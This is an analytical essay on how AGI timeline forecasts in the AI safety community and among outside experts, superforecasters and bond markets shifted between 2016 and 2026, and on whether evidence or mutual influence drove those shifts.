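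Arguments and social influence are also hard to separate. Cotra credited discussions with Carl Shulman, Christiano, Kokotajlo and others for several of her reasons. Even if she judged every argument fairly, the set she heard may have been biased. She wrote that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though almost everyone outside her circle would have said the opposite. She was less curious about those outsiders' objections than she thought she should be, and spent most of her time imagining futures in which AI developed quickly.

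Suppose there are twelve good arguments about timelines, six for an early date and six for a late one, and each should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who starts with a 20% chance of early AGI and hears all twelve will still be at 20%. If her friends tell her only five of the early ones and one of the late ones, she will end at 56%. She will have weighed each argument she heard correctly, and she can truthfully say that arguments convinced her.

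Cotra thought she also had an incentive to change her forecast slowly, because a large change would make her earlier one look less reasonable. After the update, she thought her forecast might be close to the median of the people she spent the most time with, or still later than theirs. One reader noticed that she, MIRI staff and Metaculus users argued in very different ways but gave quite similar dates, and worried that they could easily all be wrong together. The agreement would be reassuring if the arguments were independent, but people would also arrive at similar dates if they adjusted their assumptions until the answer seemed normal.

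Some forecasters have tried to rule this out by stating the order of events. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* says that its author first collected his disagreements with Cotra's report, then changed the model, and only then arrived at a shorter timeline. It also says he would have argued for a longer one if the disagreements had pointed that way. This account is more informative than a list of reasons, but it can't show why he noticed those disagreements and not others, and Kokotajlo is the first person he thanks for feedback.

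The reason a forecaster sincerely gives for changing their mind may not be the underlying one. When Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline by a year in February 2025, he said the main cause was an argument by Lifland and a colleague, but added that he probably found it convincing because recent events had shaped his intuitions.

The 2020 forecasting thread is a rare record of people influencing each other's timelines as it happened. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, 14 people posted forecasts, with medians from June 2030 to after 2100, and at least two revised theirs publicly. Ben Pace had given a 30% chance that the world would deliberately hold off building AGI until it was safe. After a reader called this very optimistic, he cut it to 15%, a figure that also included the chance of a collapse in AI research. Perez at first moved the other way, raising his probability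 of no AGI by 2100 from 5% to 15% after feedback from another researcher.

The organizers then combined Perez's forecast with another participant's, which was based on how long AI research had already been going on. Perez's median moved from 2046 to 2040, and he said the combined forecast represented his beliefs better. No development in AI had caused this six-year change. He also noticed that combining the forecasts might count the possibility of AGI through existing methods twice, since the other forecast may already have allowed for it.

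## Whether people outside the safety community moved too, and who proved right

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and Barnett all read one another's work, so it's hard to tell how much they changed their timelines because of AI results and how much because they influenced one another. Machine-learning academics, professional forecasters and bond investors have much weaker ties to the AI safety community. Their timelines should have shortened after the same events if the evidence drove the change, but stayed about the same if people in the community mostly persuaded one another.

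### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, almost all of the questions stayed the same between surveys. The dates below are when the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that each milestone will have been reached. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labor covers every occupation.

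| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | About 740 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. In the six years before that, it had moved by one year.

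That one-year shift understates the change somewhat, because a median date normally moves later as time passes without news. With a constant yearly chance of HLMI, it would have gone from 2061 to 2067. But in the spring of 2022, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato, Metaculus forecasters moved their date for weak AGI more than 13 years earlier. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer could have read the same papers.

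Many of the researchers probably hadn't been paying attention to language models. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their predictions with what AI had done. Grace had kept some milestones that AI had already reached, so that the 2022 list would match the one from 2016. The researchers predicted that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, a level it had reached in 2019. They predicted that in 2025 it would write simple sorting programs in Python, which it had done in 2021.

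Because those might have looked like trick questions, Alexander also checked five milestones that ChatGPT was the first to reach, three months after the survey closed. The researchers had predicted they were four to ten years away.

People who build vision systems or robot arms could therefore have learned a lot from ChatGPT that regular readers of LessWrong already knew. On this account both groups responded to evidence, and the researchers did so later because they saw it later. That's plausible, but the models weren't the only thing that could have changed the researchers' minds in 2023. Between the two surveys, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each published a widely publicized open letter about the dangers of AI. By October the researchers had both used the models and heard the safety community's opinions.

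### How far to trust the survey dates

Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier, while their forecast for full automation of labor moved 26 years later. The two events are nearly the same, so evidence about AI can't easily explain both changes. Alexander suspected that most respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. He cited Platt's Law, the observation that people always put human-level AI about 30 years away. A date that far off is still soon enough to be interesting, but nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

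The 2023 change is harder to dismiss, because both dates moved earlier. It also appeared under the wording that produces later dates, in which respondents are given years and asked for probabilities. Respondents asked this way in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined figure for 2022.

The near-term predictions are consistent with this, even though the average change was only one year. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were only a few years away to begin with. A task that was seven years away in 2022 would typically have been just under five years away by late 2023, so the wait shrank by about a third, as did the wait for HLMI.

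A change in who answered is less of a worry for the AI Impacts surveys than for Metaculus, where a famous release can bring in new forecasters, because AI Impacts chose people by their publications. The 2023 survey added four more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinions. They couldn't rule out that the 15% who replied thought differently from those who didn't. Adamczewski (2024) also points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves behind the published dates requires judgment.

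The researchers don't seem to have converged on a fashionable date. The uncertainty band around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to greater agreement. When asked how much their views on HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 46% of respondents said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters have little reason to follow AI safety debates. In 2022, 80 of them joined 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months. Participants worked in teams, wrote down the reasons for their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They made their last changes to the forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT's release.

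One question was when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. This standard is harder to meet than the one in Metaculus's weak question and easier than the one in its general question.

| Group | Number answering | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
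| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the general one. The superforecasters had access to the same public evidence as the Metaculus users but gave a date 20 years later for an easier test. So the safety community and people close to it must have expected AGI so soon partly because they started with different assumptions or interpreted the evidence differently.

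The institute surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and TAI a 3.8% chance. The definitions had changed, so the apparent lengthening of their timelines can't simply be attributed to ChatGPT. AGI now meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor completely, or an equally profound transformation, and TAI meant that the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year. This survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and the answers were inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

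One question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, was worded the same both times. The superforecasters' median probability went from 2.75% to 3%. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only 10 of them had answered during the tournament, compared with 58 afterwards. ChatGPT hadn't changed the superforecasters' minds much about economic growth by that winter, though some may have replied before it came out.

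### Did the superforecasters herd?

Shrinking disagreement can be a sign of herding. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by about 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by about 35%. On another question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' roughly tripled.

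The experts' figures mean little, because nine experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person could have caused most of the change. The superforecasters' convergence around 2060 is more solid, but the organizers had asked them to share arguments, which should bring people's answers closer together. For questions that wouldn't resolve for decades, the organizers also rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which gave everyone a reason to move towards the group whatever the evidence.

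The forecasters were also exposed to the safety community's views. When teams listed reasons for earlier dates, they mentioned recent AI progress and scaling laws, but also Cotra's report, Karnofsky's forecasts, other forecasts' recent shift to earlier dates, and the short timelines of people who had studied the subject longest.

This weakens an argument by Sarma and colleagues. They find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in expert surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power, which they consider independent methods. The methods use different calculations, but the people using them have often read the same few reports.

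### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning a fixed group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute also questions superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026.

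To meet the milestone, a commercially available system had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. Other forecasters' medians don't usually assume that AGI arrives this century, so comparing them directly with these dates makes these look too early. The experts' overall probability reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of their conditional distribution, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. They put the 50th percentile at 2050 and the 75th at 2065, so their unconditional median is in the late 2050s.

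Superforecasters' timelines had still shortened a lot. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In 2026, their answers implied about a 40% chance by 2047. Part of the difference is that the later question's definition left out physical work. The two groups also weren't the same people.

The panel also provides a comparison that avoids both problems. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking inventions and on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters, whose ties to AI are probably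 weaker than the experts', raised their average about twice as much as the experts did. That fits a response to evidence better than opinion spreading from the safety community, though the scale measures impact, not dates.

Outsiders therefore moved in the same direction as the safety community, but usually later, and to dates that are still decades away. The gap could come from different starting assumptions, without either group having misread the evidence. In the earlier example, a forecaster who gave the "scaling world" a 20% chance saw one strong result, and her median moved from 2070 to 2038. Someone who starts at 5% and judges the result the same way ends up at 24%, and his median moves only from 2078 to 2067. But people can also pick up their starting assumptions from friends, which leaves open whether those assumptions were based on evidence.

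### Bond yields around AI releases

Investors in US government bonds have large sums at stake and no obvious reason to care what the AI safety community thinks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines whether these investors react to new AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. Economists usually expect long-term yields to rise if people think they will be much richer in future or may not be alive to spend their savings, because either belief gives them less reason to save.

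The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and that the decline was very surprising.

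Many other things move bond yields, and GPT-4 came out days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. So Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured yields around those. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result for the 15 trading days on either side of a release had a p-value of 0.039, meaning that random dates would produce a result at least as extreme about 4% of the time. For 30 days on either side, the p-value was 0.132. A second test, which shifted the yields in time relative to the releases, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same two windows. Together, these results are moderate evidence that yields moved unusually around the releases.

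They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. It moved earlier around 17 and later around 13, which shows that Metaculus forecasters didn't treat every new model as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the median moved earlier, as expected if investors and forecasters were reacting to the same news.

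It's much less clear what the investors believed. In the simplest economic model, the average release made them expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. Shorter timelines would suggest almost the opposite. The total effect is also implausibly large. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculated from the original study that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points. Investors must then have started with a yearly chance above 3%, which, if it stayed at that level, would give better than even odds of such an outcome within about 23 years.

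Other explanations are consistent with investors having been optimistic about AI. The gains from AI might go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, and their savings would push yields down. Or AI might make government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron used official budget figures to show that when growth slows, the government loses far more in taxes than it saves in spending. Faster growth should therefore improve its finances. They estimated that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make existing US debt worth $1.3 trillion more. On this view, good news about AI raises bond prices, so yields fall.

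The most serious challenge is that the result may depend on which models were included. Nearly all the models in the original study were proprietary. Björkegren added models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 47. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the releases of the downloadable models, and the effect across all 47 was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference depending on which way the Metaculus median had moved. That difference is the strongest link between Andrews and Farboodi's result and AI timelines.

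Investors may have good reasons to treat the two kinds of model differently. But if a fall in yields, a rise, and no overall change can all count as investors taking AI seriously, I'd put little weight on the study as evidence of when they expect AGI.

### Who expected too little

Forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's contest had already underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022. Two later reviews scored predictions by people who had seen that happen.

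Epoch AI analyzed forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made around the start of that year in a survey by the AI Digest. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and they resembled the safety community in their views. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

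| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

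These people erred in both directions. They overestimated progress on one of the benchmarks in the table and underestimated it on another. They also expected far too little revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry.

The second review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), includes groups that expected slower progress. It compared forecasts with about 18 months of results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people guessed. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

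The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which Todd cites, the median prediction was about 2054, or 30 years away. The predicted date had moved later despite more than a year of progress, as Platt's Law would suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

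Todd is part of the community whose expectations he was checking, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he did report that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Some people with short timelines also expected too much. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the progress they could measure was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario followed the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Events were still much closer to the scenario than to what superforecasters expected.

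### Why accuracy doesn't settle where a belief came from

Members of the safety community seem to have predicted AI progress more accurately than outsiders. That counts heavily against the charge that their expectations had no basis, because if they had talked themselves into expecting progress that wasn't coming, they should have done worse. However, a group that always predicts fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast.

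A community's forecasting success doesn't show that each member worked anything out, because someone who copies a good forecast gets the same score as the person who made it. Suppose a forecast has an even chance of coming true by luck. Ten people who made unrelated forecasts would all be right about once in 1,000 times, but ten people who copied one forecast would all be right half the time. Anyone judging a community by its score will therefore overestimate how much its success proves, unless they know how many members thought independently.

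A good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the date of AGI. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored only slightly better than people who expected it by then, and the difference could easily have been chance. If short-range accuracy were a good guide to the date, one group should have scored clearly higher.

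This is because people can agree about the scores but disagree about what they measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important disagreement between them is how much benchmark progress reveals about progress towards AGI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness, since revenue grew faster than even people with short timelines expected.

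Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated from their grading that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the change from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates assume that progress continues at the same rate and that the later steps follow from the earlier ones as the scenario describes. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow, before counting any help from AI, because computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly. Someone who rejects the assumption about the later steps can accept all their measurements and still expect AGI in 2050.

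## Estimates that lengthened and shortened again, 2024 to 2026

Most individual timelines in the AI safety community got shorter between 2020 and 2024, a steady trend that fits several explanations. But in 2025 many forecasters lengthened their timelines, and in 2026 they shortened them again. They also tended to publish their reasons at the time, so these two years are the best available test of what changed their estimates.

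### Reasoning models and *AI 2027*

Short timelines spread rapidly through the AI world after OpenAI announced o1 and o3 in late 2024, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses" in a data center within two or three years.

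Published forecasts moved much less. Lifland's median had moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because of benchmark scores, but Kokotajlo's stayed at 2027. Metaculus's median for general AI was still 2031. The surviving record is therefore clearer evidence that the mood changed than that forecasts did.

The *AI 2027* scenario added to the excitement in April 2025. Wiblin thought its huge coverage had definitely shifted the mood, and his organization, 80,000 Hours, made a popular video about it. He also pointed out that the timelines being hyped were shorter than the writers' own, by about a year and a half for a superhuman coder.

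Kokotajlo had lengthened his timeline two months before *AI 2027* came out. Anyone who expected AGI in 2027 because of the scenario was adopting the story's date rather than its lead author's median estimate. This is a fairly clear case of social influence, because a scenario isn't a new AI result, although readers could also have learned something from the research published with it.

### Why estimates lengthened during 2025

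The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median estimates of when AGI will arrive, taken from AI Futures Project. For Ryan Greenblatt, it gives his probabilities that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development (R&D) by the start of 2029 and by the start of 2033, taken from Redwood Research, where he works.

| 2025 | Forecaster | Change | Stated trigger | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
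| Feb | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic | Argument |
| Apr | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Two versions of his team's forecasting model gave early dates | Model |
| Jul | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" | Corrected model and new result |
| Aug | Greenblatt | 25% to 15% by 2029; 50% to 45% by 2033 | No very large jump in 2025, even with GPT-5 | New results |
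| Aug | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt | Conversation |
| Nov | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to about 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | New results |
| Nov | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new forecasting model | Model |

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. "Downlift" probably refers to a trial METR had just published, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

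Only two of the seven changes rest on AI results alone. Three of Lifland's changes came at least partly from his team's models. In April the two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own estimate was 2030 because the models might be wrong or leave something out. Wiblin reports that the team's first round of modeling left out how improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Including this lengthened their timelines by one to two years.

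Lifland made this correction because he found that he should have given a later date all along. Nothing had happened in AI to make AGI look further away, and he wasn't copying anyone, so neither of the usual explanations applies.

Greenblatt's revision is the best example of disappointing results lengthening a timeline. He had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, with a time horizon of about eight hours by August, but GPT-5 fell well short. He expected AI R&D to start speeding up substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. That was four years away if time horizons doubled every 170 days. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he thought full automation would probably take more than another year.

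His move from 25% to 15% was a moderate response, requiring evidence only about 1.9 times as likely if automation comes after the start of 2029 as if it comes before. A reader still asked whether he had given too much weight to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

Kokotajlo's August revision is harder to classify. He announced it the day after talking to Greenblatt, and he recommended Greenblatt's analysis and agreed with its direction. He could already see the results Greenblatt was using, so the conversation seems to have changed how he interpreted them. But their forecasts still differed. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that time horizons would soon double about twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt gave that 10% or 15%. Kokotajlo's median also stayed years earlier than Greenblatt's date for automating AI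 R&D.

Metaculus forecasters moved the same way. Their median date for general AI moved 28 months later, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by late January 2026, the latest dated reading available. Nearly half of that change could be because 13 months passed without AGI.

### Measured progress during the gloom

Benchmark progress didn't slow down during this period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks into a single scale. Wiblin discussed it in a second review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July. According to him, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after the first reasoning model arrived in September 2024.

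| Period | ECI | Timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Starts rising faster | Some shorten |
| Rest of 2025 | Keeps rising at the faster rate | Most lengthen |
| First half of 2026 | Keeps rising at the faster rate | Most shorten |

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models. Wiblin noted that other methods find a smaller acceleration, but even the most pessimistic one shows AI advancing as fast in late 2025 as at any time before.

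Wiblin concluded that moods had swung "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality" since 2021. One example supports him. In autumn 2025, many people said AI wouldn't be able to do significant jobs without a breakthrough such as continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills on the job as people do. By the following summer most of them had become optimistic, though Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning. Either the new agents had shown that this obstacle mattered less than people thought, or it had never been the real reason for their pessimism.

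A good reply to Wiblin, much of which comes from his own first review, is that forecasters learned things in 2025 that a benchmark index leaves out.

Poor generalization was one of them. Developers had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, but it mostly didn't. The models got much better at logic but still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline, because it ruled out one route to unexpectedly fast progress. The index could still keep rising on trend without that route.

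The cost of running the models was another. Wiblin reported in January that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them longer to think. Companies could raise thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips to raise it to a hundred minutes for ordinary questions. Some agents already cost as much per hour as a human software engineer.

Finally, as Dwarkesh Patel had complained, AI seemed much less useful at work than its scores suggested.

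Two of these reasons soon looked weaker. By July, Wiblin had partly withdrawn the argument about cost, because an analysis of METR's data found that AI agents had stayed at around 3% of the cost of human workers even as their tasks got longer. AI also became more useful, and Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026. Someone who had lengthened their timeline for these reasons was right to shorten it again, even though the trend in the ECI hadn't changed.

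Poor generalization held up better as a reason for caution. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

Results that match a trend can also disappoint people who, like Greenblatt, had expected AI to beat it.

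### The reversal after Claude Opus 4.5

In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents were slop and would take another decade to get right. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. In December, after trying the new agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers reacting similarly that month. These programmers were using the agents on their own work, so their reactions are better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score.

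Forecasts were slower to shorten. Metaculus's median moved later, from June 2033 in late October to November 2033 in late January, two months after the release. In January, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were also close to the furthest-off dates they had given. Wiblin finished his explanation of why everyone had become pessimistic just as the pessimism was ending, and he later called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

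AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts three times in 2026. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main trigger |
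|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2 | AC | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | New time horizon data and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Aug 16 | AC | Mid-2028 to Nov 2027 | Mid-2030 to Jan 2030 | New forecasting methods |
| Nov 10 | SAR | About the end of 2028 to 2027 | Later than Jan 2030 (inferred) to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April revision mostly followed new results. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited time horizons for three new models and METR's improved measurements. METR (2026) had added tasks and rebuilt its testing system in January, which changed its estimates for older models too. Partly for these reasons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

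Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He did this because Opus 4.6 impressed him, not because a measurement required it. The change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His median moved about a year and a half, so perhaps a third of that shift came from his impression of the model.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues listed other people's opinions among their reasons. Some researchers they respected at AI companies expected automated R&D even sooner and were repeating the prediction with more conviction. They gave this only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

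The August revision was smaller and came mainly from new methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added one forecast based on revenue and another based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought programmers were working at 2 times their normal speed, and that an AC would correspond to 20 times. The gain over normal speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, the simple version of this method gives May 2028.

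He chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought the true figure was longer than the 3.6 months suggested by surveys of Anthropic's staff. With 3.6 months, the method would have given a date around the end of 2027. Deferring to his colleagues therefore made this forecast about six months later, which is a counterexample to the view that deference in the community always shortens timelines.

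Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year in the first half of 2026. He counted five developments in favor of earlier AGI, including useful agents, revenue and cheaper thinking time. He counted one against it, AI's poor performance at messy work. He thought a one-year change was typical of the people he read. Paul Christiano wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

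The LessWrong chart of repeat forecasters shows that the reversal was widespread. During 2025, the estimates of Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Everyone who revised their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including the person who compiled the chart.

The compiler used loose definitions and rounded dates, and guessed some of the uncertainty ranges. The chart also leaves out people who saw no reason to publish a new number.

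If eight people revised independently and were equally likely to move earlier or later, all eight would move earlier only once in 256 times, so something they had in common probably moved them. They had all seen Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and many of them also read one another, so the agreement fits shared evidence and herding equally well. In an example of herding, the compiler wrote that other people's revisions gave him a sense of how he might soon revise, and he took that as a reason to revise right away.

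### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks to review Anthropic's internal data and hold about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

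METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this was mainly Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Analysis | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
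| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

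Doubling the overall speed of progress takes a much larger increase in researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if computing power grows as before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter about equally, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Since the easy discoveries also run out sooner, she guessed about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported twelve.

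Greenblatt had already said what would change his mind. In his April post for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he doubted Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos, a larger model it had just announced, but said that believing the claim would radically shorten his timelines. People who sharply changed their estimates after METR's report were responding to the kind of evidence that a skeptical forecaster had named seven months earlier.

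### The forecasters' under-4% surprise

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All six now expected a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the update.

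Suppose a forecaster believes, before reading METR's report, that there is only a 4% chance that the speed-up is 1.7 or more. Suppose too that METR would publish such a high estimate 60% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should raise the 4% to 20%, which means she would still think METR had probably overestimated the speed-up.

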